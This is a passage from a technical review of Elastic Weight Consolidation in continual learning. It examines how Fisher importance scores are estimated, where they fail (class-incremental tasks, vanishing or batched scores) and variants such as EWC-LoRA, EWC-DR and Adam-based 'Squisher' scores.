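Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used the scores to ask whether a network gives each task its own weights or shares them. They computed the Fisher matrix of each task and divided it by its trace, which gives two matrices, $P$ and $Q$, whose diagonals each sum to 1. They defined the overlap as $1-d^2$, where $d$ is the Fréchet distance between the two matrices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because both traces equal 1, the definition simplifies to

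$$\text{overlap}=1-d^2=\mathrm{tr}\left[(PQ)^{1/2}\right]$$

For diagonal matrices with entries $a_i$ and $b_i$, the overlap is $\sum_i\sqrt{a_i b_i}$. It is 0 if no weight has a positive score on both tasks, and 1 if one task's scores are a fixed multiple of the other's. The overlap can be well above 0 even when the two tasks rank the weights in opposite orders. For example, with two weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on one task and 0.1 and 0.9 on the other give an overlap of 0.6.

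The network in this experiment had six hidden layers of 100 units. When the two tasks differed only in an 8-by-8 square of scrambled pixels in the middle of the image, the overlap was high in every layer. When the square was 26 by 26, most of the image, the overlap was low in the early layers and high near the output. This makes sense because scrambling changes what each pixel means, so the early layers have to differ between tasks, but the ten digit labels stay the same, so the last layers can serve both.

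However, the overlap is computed from the scores, so it cannot show that they are right. If Fisher information missed some weights that both tasks need, the overlap would miss them too.

### Adding noise to the weights

A more direct test is to damage the weights and watch what happens. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game, Breakout, and then had it play ten full games with fresh random noise added to its weights at every time step. They compared three patterns of noise over a range of magnitudes:

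- uniform noise, equally strong on every weight;
- inverse-Fisher noise, with variance $1/(F_i+\lambda)$, which is strongest on the weights with the lowest scores and so imitates the changes that EWC permits;
- null-space noise, confined to directions in which the Fisher matrix predicts no change in output at all. For a diagonal matrix, these are the weights with a score of zero.

Inverse-Fisher noise, which moves mostly low-scoring weights, hurt the agent less than uniform noise, which moves all weights equally. This was true whichever game the agent had learned. So the scores do help identify which weights matter, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that the Fisher diagonal is a good estimate of importance.

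Null-space noise lowered the agent's score as much as inverse-Fisher noise did. It should have been harmless according to the formula $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$, which gives exactly zero for any change $d$ within the null space, however large. Some weights that the scores mark as irrelevant must therefore matter, at least when they move far enough or all move together. The match between the two curves also suggests that the damage from inverse-Fisher noise comes from the weights with a score of zero, where that noise is strongest. If a network has many such weights, the two noise patterns are nearly the same.

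Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe the fault as being "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". In EWC's Bayesian terms, a score of zero means that the old data place no limit on the weight, so any value would do. The noise test shows that this is false. The method underestimates uncertainty about the score. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this underestimating uncertainty about the parameters, which is confusing because a Gaussian with zero precision is infinitely wide.

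A weight can have a Fisher score of zero and still matter. A common type of unit outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the sum is -0.5 on every input used to compute the scores. Small changes to the unit's incoming weights then have no effect on its output, so their Fisher scores are exactly zero. Raising the unit's constant by 0.4 still changes nothing, but raising it by 0.6 makes the output positive, and the unit starts to send a signal to every unit it feeds. Limited sampling can have a similar effect. In the Atari runs, the program computed each game's scores from 100 batches of 32 stored moments of play, so a weight that matters only in rare situations could easily score zero.

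False zeros are a particular problem for EWC. If a needed weight gets a score of zero, the penalty doesn't constrain it at all, and training on the next task will move it as far as that task's loss requires. A high score on a useless weight does less harm, because the network loses only a little of its capacity to learn.

### Equal scores and random scores

The permuted-digit experiments favoured Fisher scores over equal ones, but the result does not hold everywhere. *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) compared EWC with two other penalties, one that gives every weight a score of 1 and one that draws each score at random between 0 and 1. The experiments used a six-layer image classifier on three datasets, each split into a sequence of tasks, and told the network which task each test image came from. The table gives average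 final accuracy after one epoch per task, with average forgetting in brackets, both in percentage points. Forgetting is the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final one.

| Dataset | No penalty | EWC | Equal scores | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 55.3 (9.1) | 62.5 (2.1) | 63.9 (0.2) | 64.0 (0.1) |
| Oxford Flowers, 17 tasks | 37.9 (13.4) | 41.3 (10.6) | 59.5 (1.2) | 58.5 (3.6) |
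| Caltech-256, 32 tasks | 40.1 (6.2) | 41.9 (5.6) | 55.1 (1.9) | 56.3 (1.6) |

On every dataset, EWC did better than training without a penalty, but a penalty with random importance scores did better than EWC. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-100 and Oxford Flowers with 30 epochs per task. So EWC can reduce forgetting even where its importance scores are worse than random ones.

Lubana and colleagues trace the problem to differences in scores between layers. EWC's average score was much lower in the layers near the output, where earlier work had found that changes cause most forgetting. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve this, because the pull on each weight, $\eta\lambda F_i$, has to stay small enough for stable training, and the weight with the highest score reaches the limit first. In a network with 1.2 million weights, training with EWC became unstable when $\eta\lambda F_i$ exceeded 1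 for just five weights. If the highest score is a thousand times a typical score in the last layers, then any stable $\lambda$ moves a typical weight in those layers less than 0.1% of the way back to its old value per step. When Lubana and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every layer had the same average, forgetting fell.

Part of the difference between layers comes from an arbitrary choice of scale. If you multiply the incoming weights and the constant of a unit of the type described above by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. But the Fisher scores of the incoming weights fall by a factor of 100, and those of the outgoing weights rise by the same factor. A given percentage change in a weight has the same effect as before, so the scores are still valid measures of sensitivity, but comparing raw scores from different layers is a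 poor way to judge which layer matters more.

The table's results may not hold for Fisher scores in general. Lubana and colleagues computed their scores as a running average during training, whereas the original method computes them at the end of a task. They also chose $\lambda$ on the first three tasks and noted that good settings were hard to find on the two datasets with few images per class, where EWC did worst. They designed a different update that avoids the instability and uses each weight's importance to old tasks relative to the current one. With this update, EWC's scores reached 63.8%, 60.0% and 56.2% on the three datasets, about level with equal or random scores.

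The more recent *Fishers for Free?* (2025), by contrast, tested EWC on three continual-learning set-ups, including CIFAR-100, and found that Fisher scores worked significantly better than equal ones. Together with the permuted digits and the EPFL replication, this makes it hard to argue that the scores are useless. One possible explanation for all these results is that Fisher scores are a reasonable guide to which weights matter within a layer, but their scale across layers can be misleading enough to cancel the benefit.

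### When the network must tell old classes from new

EWC does worst in a setting that tests something other than its importance scores. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) trained networks on the same sequences of tasks and varied only what the networks had to do at test time. In task-incremental learning, the network receives each image along with the identity of its task. In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the task identity, but the possible answers are the same for every task. In class-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the task identity and has to choose among all the classes from all the tasks.

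They used ten permuted-digit tasks and also "split MNIST", which presents the digits in five pairs: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The domain-incremental version of split MNIST asks only whether a digit is the first or second of its pair, which amounts to telling even from odd. Average accuracy over all tasks, in per cent, was:

| Test | No protection | EWC | Training on all data together |
|---|---|---|---|
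| Split, task-incremental | 87.2 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Split, domain-incremental | 59.2 | 64.0 | 98.4 |
| Split, class-incremental | 19.9 | 20.0 | 97.9 |
| Permuted, task-incremental | 81.8 | 94.7 | 97.7 |
| Permuted, domain-incremental | 78.5 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Permuted, class-incremental | 17.3 | 25.0 | 97.6 |

On the class-incremental split test, EWC scored no better than about 20%, which is what a network scores if it recognises only the last two digits it learned. Methods that mixed in stored or artificially generated examples of old digits scored above 90%.

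*Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) offers the explanation that holding old weights in place cannot teach a network to tell apart classes it never sees together. If the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the next is to do the same for dogs, neither task requires the network to tell a white cat from a white dog. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* also identifies telling such classes apart as a challenge of class-incremental learning.

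Lesort and colleagues give a small example. A classifier has one weight vector per class and picks the class whose vector has the largest product with the input. Task one has the point (-1, 1) in class 0 and the point (1, 1) in class 1, and the vectors (-1, 0) and (1, 0) separate them. Now freeze those vectors completely. Task two has (0, -2) in class 2 and (-3, -2) in class 3, and the new vectors (1, 2) and (-1, 3) separate these. Each task on its own is solved perfectly. With all four classes in competition, the products are:

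| Input | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (-1, 1), true class 0 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1), true class 1 | -1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, -2), true class 2 | 0 | 0 | -4 | -6 |
| (-3, -2), true class 3 | 3 | -3 | -7 | -3 |

Every point ends up in the wrong class, although no old weight has changed. Training on task two with all four classes competing could fix the last two rows, because those points are available. It could not reliably fix the first two, because the old points are gone by the time the new vectors exist.

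This is consistent with the Bayesian argument for EWC, in which the exact posterior after task A keeps everything that A's data can contribute. That posterior would also cover the vectors of future classes, and would give little probability to (-1, 3) because that vector misclassifies the point (-1, 1). EWC's penalty doesn't keep this information because it only measures how far existing weights have moved from their old values.

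Class-incremental failure is weak evidence against Fisher scores, because even perfect scores would not prevent it. The domain-incremental result on split MNIST is stronger evidence. The outputs are the same for every task, and joint training reached 98.4% accuracy with the same network, so a good set of weights exists. EWC reached 64.0%, only about five points above training without protection. Either no good solution lay close enough to the old weights, or the scores did not describe the region around those weights well enough for EWC to find one.

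Even the good task-incremental result took unusual tuning. Other researchers had reported poor results for EWC on the same test, and van de Ven and Tolias got EWC to match the better methods only by making $\lambda$ several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They explain that two digits are so easy to tell apart that the gradients, and therefore the Fisher scores, are tiny by the end of training, as in the logistic unit.

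### Large pretrained models

Most networks now in use start from a large pretrained model, and EWC is awkward to apply to these because storing an old value and a score for every weight triples the memory. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) combines EWC with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and learns a change to it of the form $AB$, where $A$ is tall and narrow and $B$ is short and wide. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and an inner width of 10, LoRA trains 20,000 numbers instead of a million.

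Their method, EWC-LoRA, trains one such pair per task and then adds $AB$ to the weights. The penalty applies to the resulting change in each weight of the full matrix:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}^2$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the running total of that weight's Fisher scores on earlier tasks. Because the old weights are the starting point, the change is simply $AB$, and the program needs no separate copy of them.

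Zheng and colleagues tested it on a pretrained image model in class-incremental learning, with ten tasks for each dataset except DomainNet, which had five. Final accuracy in per cent was:

| Dataset | LoRA, no penalty | EWC-LoRA | Best rival method | Training on all data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
| DomainNet | 69.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
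| ImageNet-A | 40.0 | 59.9 | 57.6 | 65.0 |

The penalty added about nine points on average. It helped less on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renderings of objects, where it made new tasks harder to learn. Zheng and colleagues expect the Fisher estimates to become less accurate as the sequence of tasks gets longer.

These results are far better than the 20% on split MNIST, although both tests are class-incremental. Pretraining is probably the main reason. The model starts the first task with features that distinguish many kinds of object, so it depends less on training on the classes together. Even without a penalty, it reached 83% on CIFAR-100.

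On CIFAR-100, Zheng and colleagues kept the general method and changed how they computed importance. Scores computed once on the pretrained model, before any task, gave 83.9%, hardly better than no penalty. Separate scores for the entries of $A$ and $B$ gave 86.4%, and scores for the full matrix, updated after every task, gave 87.9%. Separate scores are less accurate because the effect of changing an entry of $A$ depends on the entries of $B$ that multiply it. These results suggest that it matters which weights the penalty protects, at least in this model. None of the variants gave every weight the same score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from Fisher information.

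The evidence from language models is mixed. On a sequence of five text-classification datasets, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.4% with T5-large, compared with 75.0% for a rival low-rank method. With a small LLaMA model it averaged 63.1%, compared with 60.3% for the best rival. But *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tested EWC on a model that continued its general training on specialised text, and there EWC reduced forgetting only by severely limiting what the model learned. Using Fisher information to select the training text led to less forgetting and more learning than EWC, so the information may be useful in a form other than a penalty.

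Wiest changed the scores so that examples the network already classifies confidently no longer count for less. The new versions matched or improved on ordinary EWC across classification, image segmentation, language, forecasting and image generation. They also outperformed EWC-DR, a classifier-specific correction introduced in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026).

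In one recent case the penalty itself seems to have failed. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, trained a model to reconstruct brain scans from healthy people, then from patients with various conditions, and finally from people with brain tumours. They measured forgetting in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, which reflects how closely a reconstruction matches the original point by point. With EWC, the model lost up to 10.2 decibels on earlier kinds of scan, compared with 5.9 without any protection. Their own method, which freezes whole modules that it identifies as important, lost 0.03.

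On another measure, structural similarity, EWC scored 0.835, slightly higher than no protection (0.829) and the freezing method (0.810). The model was trained on structural similarity, and EWC computes its importance scores from the training loss, so it may have protected what that loss measures and left other aspects of the images unprotected.

### Change in weights and change in outputs

If the scores rank weights correctly, the Fisher-weighted distance a network's weights have moved should predict how much the network has forgotten. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor*, while studying why language models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own correct answers, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce answers from elsewhere.

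For the detailed comparison they built a small version of the problem. A three-layer network learned to classify items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different output patterns solved the task equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network in various ways, recorded how much of the clothing task it forgot, and fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each candidate measure. The share of variation that each curve explained ($R^2$) was:

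| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old outputs, on the new task's inputs | 0.96 |
| The same with the two distributions in the opposite order | 0.93 |
| Fisher-weighted change in weights | 0.58 |
| Largest stretching effect of the weight change (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

They computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, as EWC does, but the Fisher-weighted measure of weight change predicted forgetting much less well than the change in outputs on the new task, which requires no old data. Some networks' weights changed a lot without causing forgetting, while other networks forgot after small changes. The Fisher-weighted measure beat the plain sum of absolute changes but only tied with the spectral norm, which uses no information about importance. The table doesn't include an unweighted sum of squares, so it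 doesn't isolate what the Fisher weighting adds.

Fisher-weighted change approximates KL divergence only when the weights change little, and ordinary fine-tuning can move them well beyond that range, which may explain the result. None of these networks trained under an EWC penalty, which would have kept their high-scoring weights closer to their old values, where the approximation is more accurate. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against Fisher scores as a general predictor of forgetting than against their use in EWC.

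Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels for the digits would keep the network's outputs as close as possible to the old ones, and trained the network on those labels. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the change in outputs is a cause of forgetting, or close to one.

The relationship is weaker in large models. In the same paper's language-model experiments, $R^2$ for KL divergence fell to 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across a range of models, methods and datasets, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. That analysis estimated KL divergence from only 100 examples, which may explain some of the scatter.

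Protecting outputs doesn't always work better than protecting weights. Van de Ven and Tolias also tested learning without forgetting, which trains the network to keep producing its old outputs for the new task's images. On split MNIST it beat EWC in all three scenarios, scoring 71.5% to EWC's 64.0% in the domain-incremental one. On permuted digits with known tasks it scored 69.8%, worse than no protection at all, while EWC scored 94.7%. The scrambled images of one task have almost nothing in common with those of another, so the network's old outputs for the new images contain little information about what it learned before.

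## How much does the answer depend on how Fisher information is computed?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no official code for EWC and did not describe in detail how they computed its importance scores. Other researchers have computed them in different ways, and van de Ven notes that they rarely say which one they used. Two papers can therefore report results for "EWC" while using different scores. A poor result may come from how Fisher information was calculated rather than from Fisher information itself.

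### Five estimators

The definition of a diagonal Fisher score contains two averages. One runs over inputs from the old task, and the other over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Van de Ven compared five ways of handling them:

| Estimator | Inputs | Labels | What the program squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All old training examples | Every possible label, weighted by its predicted probability | Each example's gradient |
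| Exact on a subset | 500 random examples | As above | Each example's gradient |
| Sampled | All examples | One random label per example, drawn from the predictions | Each example's gradient |
| Empirical | All examples | The dataset's label | Each example's gradient |
| Batched | All examples, in groups of 128 | The dataset's label | The combined gradient of each group |

The exact version needs one gradient per possible label for every example, so a task with 100 classes takes 100 gradients per image. The sampled version needs only one gradient per example and is right on average, but it is noisy when the network is confident. For the logistic unit with $x=1$ and a predicted probability of 0.99, the true score is 0.0099. The random label is "yes" 99% of the time, contributing 0.0001, and "no" 1% of the time, contributing 0.9801. With 500 such examples the estimate is typically off by about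 44%, and with 10,000 by about 10%.

The empirical version also needs one gradient per example. Chaudhry and colleagues recommended it for EWC because the exact version takes a lot of computation and because a well-trained network's predictions should be close to the true labels.

The batched version probably exists because batch operations in PyTorch, a widely used software framework, return only the combined gradient of a batch. A program that needs individual gradients has to process examples one at a time, which is slow. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square the combined gradient instead. Van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common version in published work.

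### Averaging before squaring

Combining gradients across examples before squaring them can hide a weight's importance. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to some weight is +1 on one example and -1 on another. The average of the squared slopes is 1, but the square of the average slope is 0, even though both predictions depend on the weight.

*Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (2018) gives a formula for the size of this effect. For random batches of $M$ examples from a dataset of $N$, the expected square of a batch's average slope is

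$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = w\,h + (1-w)\,\bar g^2, \qquad w = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-1}$$

where $h$ is the average of the individual squared slopes, which is the empirical Fisher score, and $\bar g$ is the average slope over the whole dataset. With batches of one, $w$ is 1 and the formula gives $h$. With batches of 128 from a large dataset, $w$ is about 1/128.

At a minimum of the loss, $\bar g$ is zero, so the batched score is about 1/128 of the empirical score for every weight. The ranking of the weights stays the same on average, and a larger $\lambda$ compensates for the smaller scores. (Van de Ven's printed formula sums the gradients in a batch, which would make the scores larger, but the experiments needed a larger $\lambda$, which is consistent with averaging the gradients.) The scores are also noisier, since 10,000 images make only 78 batches. If a single batch contains the whole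 dataset, only $\bar g^2$ remains, and every weight scores about zero whether it matters or not. *ASDL* (2023), which describes a software library for such calculations, also warns that large batches lose the information about curvature.

From the second task on, the EWC penalty can disturb this calculation because it keeps weights from reaching the new task's minimum, so $\bar g$ is not zero at the end of training. The $\bar g^2$ term doesn't shrink with the batch size. Batched scores should therefore exaggerate the importance of weights whose best values differ between the old and new tasks.

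### Results over 30 runs

Van de Ven tested the five estimators on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10. Both split a dataset into five tasks of two classes each, and the CIFAR-10 images are small colour photographs. The networks were given the task each test image came from. They trained for 2,000 steps per task. Each accuracy below is the average of 30 runs with different random seeds, at the best $\lambda$ for that estimator, and the ± values are standard errors.

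| Estimator | Split MNIST, accuracy (%) | Split CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | Split CIFAR-10, training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact on 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled | 99.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Batched | 99.11 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

On Split MNIST, the choice of estimator made no real difference to the best accuracy, but the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version to reach it. Someone who copies $\lambda$ from another paper but computes the scores differently may therefore end up with almost no penalty, or with one so strong that the network can't learn.

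Van de Ven concludes that exact scores work substantially better on Split CIFAR-10, but the evidence is weaker than "substantially" suggests. The exact version beat the empirical one by 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the runs are independent. All five estimators, however, beat training without a penalty by about 14 points or more.

The training times are a better argument for exact scores. Computing them on 500 examples took one second longer than the batched shortcut, so the shortcut saves almost no time on these tasks. When computing power is short, Van de Ven advises using fewer examples and keeping the calculation for each one exact. The exact calculation takes little compute with two classes per task, but with 100 classes, 500 examples would need 50,000 gradients.

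Wiest compared sampled and empirical scores on a harder problem, ten 20-class tasks from ImageNet-R with a pretrained image model. Wiest rescaled every set of scores to the same average to remove differences in scale. Over ten orderings of the classes, sampled labels gave 64.8% and the dataset's labels gave 64.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from -0.2 to 1.4 points, so this test doesn't show a clear difference between the two either.

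### The case against the empirical Fisher

The "empirical Fisher" is computed with labels from the dataset, not from the network's predictions, so Kunstner and colleagues argue that, despite its name, it is not an estimate of Fisher information from data. The two quantities match at a minimum of the loss only if some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities of the labels and there is enough data, relative to the size of the model, to find that setting.

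Suppose the logistic unit is trained on 100 examples, all with $x=1$ and 99 of them labelled "yes", and it predicts "yes" with probability 0.99. Each "yes" example contributes 0.0001 to the empirical score, and the single "no" example contributes 0.9801. The average is 0.0099, which equals the true Fisher information. A large network could instead memorise the "no" example and give probability 0.99 to all 100 correct labels. Every example would then contribute 0.0001, and the empirical score would be about a hundredth of the true one. Kunstner and colleagues expect this kind of discrepancy in deep learning, where networks often fit their training data almost perfectly.

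The failure is more extreme when a network predicts a number instead of a label. With a squared-error loss, the true Fisher score is the average squared slope of the prediction, no matter how well the network fits the data. The empirical score multiplies each squared slope by the squared error. If the network fits every example perfectly, all the empirical scores are zero, so EWC would protect no parameters.

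The empirical Fisher can differ from the true Fisher even when a model is accurate. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data that violated the model's assumptions and found that the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong even at the minimum of the loss. Those models classified at least 85% of examples correctly, compared with 73% for a model whose assumptions held.

The conditions can still hold well enough in practice. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, found that the empirical Fisher approached the true Fisher as the sample grew, and that about 500 samples were needed for a good approximation.

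Most of the evidence from Kunstner and colleagues concerns optimisation, where the matrix rescales each training step. On one housing dataset, updates using the empirical Fisher moved the weights in nearly the opposite direction from updates using the true Fisher. EWC mainly needs the relative sizes of the scores, which is a weaker requirement. Wiest's derivation also gives the empirical Fisher its own meaning, as the average squared change in the loss on each old example. But Kunstner and colleagues point out that using a sampled label takes no more computation than using the dataset's label, and van de Ven reports identical training times for the two, so convenience is a poor reason to prefer the empirical version.

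Examples the network gets wrong dominate the empirical score, which is a further drawback for EWC. When Wiest trained a small two-class network with 5% of the training labels flipped, the flipped examples supplied 78% of the trace of the empirical Fisher matrix. A method that uses such scores would mostly protect the weights that affect mislabelled examples. The exact version doesn't use the dataset's labels, so a wrong label can affect it only by changing what the network learns.

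### Vanishing scores and reversed logits

Liu and Chang made the opposite end of this problem, the examples a network gets right with confidence, the centre of their criticism in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. Their analysis looks at the last layer, which produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a weight leading to class $k$, one example contributes

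$$(p_k - y_k)^2\, a^2$$

to the score, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $a$ is the input that the weight multiplies. When the network is confident and right, $p_k$ is close to $y_k$ for every class, and all the contributions vanish.

Liu and Chang present this as a fault of the Fisher information matrix, but their formula uses the dataset's labels, so it describes the empirical Fisher. The true Fisher contribution is $p_k(1-p_k)\,a^2$, which also vanishes, but much more slowly. In the logistic unit, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.99 divides the true contribution by 24 and the empirical one by 1,600. Scores computed from the true Fisher would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

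Their remedy, EWC-DR, multiplies every logit by -1 before the program computes the loss for the importance scores. The network's actual predictions and its training on new tasks don't change. With reversed logits, a confident correct prediction looks like a confident mistake, which has a large gradient. The table gives the contribution of one example to the logistic unit's score, with $x=1$:

| Probability of the correct label | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Reversed logits |
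|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

In this two-class case, the reversed score equals the squared slope for the wrong label, which is what the empirical Fisher would be if every label in the dataset were flipped. It no longer estimates Fisher information or predicts small changes in output. At $p = 0.99$, changing the weight by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.00005, but putting the reversed score into $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$ gives 0.0049, which is about a hundred times too large.

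The reversed score may still be a better guide for EWC, which arguably needs to predict the damage from large changes to weights. The score ranks the three weights in the earlier worked example (0, 2.2 and 4.6) in the same order as the damage from removing them, whereas Fisher information ranks them in the opposite order. For a confident prediction, the score also approaches $x^2$, the squared slope of the logit, so it measures how strongly the weight affects the network's output before softmax flattens the effect.

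Liu and Chang tested the method in class-incremental learning without stored examples. In some runs the network learned half the classes first and the rest in five further tasks. In others it learned the classes in 20 equal tasks. Accuracy after the last task, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | Half first: EWC | Half first: EWC-DR | 20 equal tasks: EWC | 20 equal tasks: EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
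| CIFAR-100 | 14.6 | 50.2 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet-Subset | 11.4 | 66.2 | 5.3 | 17.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.7 | 38.2 | 5.3 | 12.1 |

They also fine-tuned a pretrained vision-and-language model on four tasks in turn. One task was to judge whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. By the end of the sequence, EWC's accuracy on that task had fallen from 72.9% to 52.1%, losing 91% of its gain over guessing, while EWC-DR's had fallen from 72.8% to 66.5%. The two methods learned new tasks about equally well. Liu and Chang don't present EWC-DR as the best available method, and some newer methods did better on CIFAR-100.

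These gains are large, but they don't show that ordinary Fisher scores rank the weights badly. Liu and Chang ran their experiments with PyCIL, one of the libraries that square the combined gradient of a batch, and they didn't test exact scores. The gains could also come from the larger scale of EWC-DR's scores. For images of one CIFAR-100 class, the scores of the last-layer weights leading to that class added up to 0.219 under EWC and 41.38 under EWC-DR, which is nearly 190 times as large. A fair comparison has to tune $\lambda$ separately for each method over a very wide range, but their published sweep covers only EWC-DR.

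Wiest tuned both EWC and EWC-DR and found less consistent gains from EWC-DR. On ImageNet-R, EWC reached 59.8% with its best $\lambda$ of 333, and EWC-DR reached 56.9% with its best $\lambda$ of 3. The two tied at 59.7% on a sequence of language tasks. On image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, EWC-DR scored 30.8% on the standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, while EWC scored 9.5%, hardly better than no protection.

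Wiest's method deals with vanishing scores more directly. It divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's outputs. In the logistic unit, this leaves $x^2$ regardless of the predicted probability, so confident and uncertain examples count equally. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also slightly reduces the influence of examples that the network fits almost perfectly. In the ImageNet-R test with rescaled scores, the method raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1 points for the gain. It made no clear difference on the language tasks. In the network with 5% flipped labels, it reduced the flipped examples' share of the trace from 78% to 5%.

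On the segmentation problem, Wiest's method scored 46.8%, well above EWC-DR. So removing the effect of confidence seems to help a lot on some problems and little or not at all on others.

### Reusing the optimiser's squared gradients

A program may not have to compute importance scores separately at all. Adam, one of the most common training algorithms, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight and uses it to set the size of each weight's steps:

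$$v_t = \beta\, v_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat g_t^2$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the average slope over the batch at step $t$, and $\beta$ is usually 0.999. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues proposed using $v_t$ as the importance score. They called it the "Squisher", short for "squared gradient accumulator as an approximation of the Fisher". In their experiments, computing ordinary empirical Fisher scores for EWC took about 1,250 seconds, while loading and rescaling Adam's values took less than one second.

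Unlike exact Fisher information, the Squisher uses the dataset's labels, averages the gradients in each batch before squaring them, and includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights had other values. With $\beta$ at 0.999, the latest 1,000 steps supply about 63% of the average. Li and colleagues mistakenly give 10,000 steps. To restore the scale for EWC, they multiply the result by the number of examples in the ordinary Fisher calculation. They give no formal justification for this rule of thumb, and suggest searching for the best $\lambda$ around that value.

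Their results when the network knows the task, averaged over five runs, were as follows, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Empirical Fisher | Squisher | Squisher without rescaling | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59 | 98.59 | 98.85 | 95.93 |
| Permuted MNIST | 94.55 | 94.47 | 92.05 | 78.17 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.53 | 61.82 |

Li and colleagues write that the Squisher did slightly better than the Fisher on all three benchmarks, but it did slightly worse in their tables. They also describe the baseline both as training without a penalty and as using a penalty with equal scores, so the comparison with it is weaker evidence that Fisher scores beat equal ones. On Split CIFAR-100, leaving out the rescaling lowered performance by nearly 14 points and eliminated the advantage over the baseline, even though it didn't change the ranking of the weights.

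The Squisher was less reliable when the network wasn't given the task's identity. On permuted digits in class-incremental learning, it reached 29.6% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the Fisher and 46.7% for the baseline. In domain-incremental learning, it did better than the Fisher on two benchmarks and worse on the third.

Because Adam updates its average at every step, the Squisher gives every weight a score throughout training without extra computation. But before the network reaches a minimum, the average slope $\bar g$ is large for many weights, and with big batches the $\bar g^2$ term can dominate. A high score then mostly means that the loss is currently pushing the weight hard in one direction, not that the output is sensitive to it. Li and colleagues saw a related problem when they merged several trained language models into one by averaging the models' weights in proportion to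 their scores. Using the checkpoints that had performed best on their own tasks, instead of the fully trained models, lowered average accuracy from 58.0% to 55.1% with Squisher scores but raised it from 53.6% to 59.0% with Fisher scores. They suggest that Adam's averages had not yet settled at those checkpoints.

Sampling labels from the network's own predictions would avoid the early-training problem, even with batches. The expected slope for each example is then zero, as in the KL derivation, so products of slopes from different examples average out to zero. This makes the squared average slope of a batch, multiplied by the batch size, an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher score at any stage of training. Li and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Lin and colleagues. Adam's own gradients use the dataset's labels, so sampling labels requires a second gradient calculation per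 batch.

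## Do other measures of importance pick the same weights?

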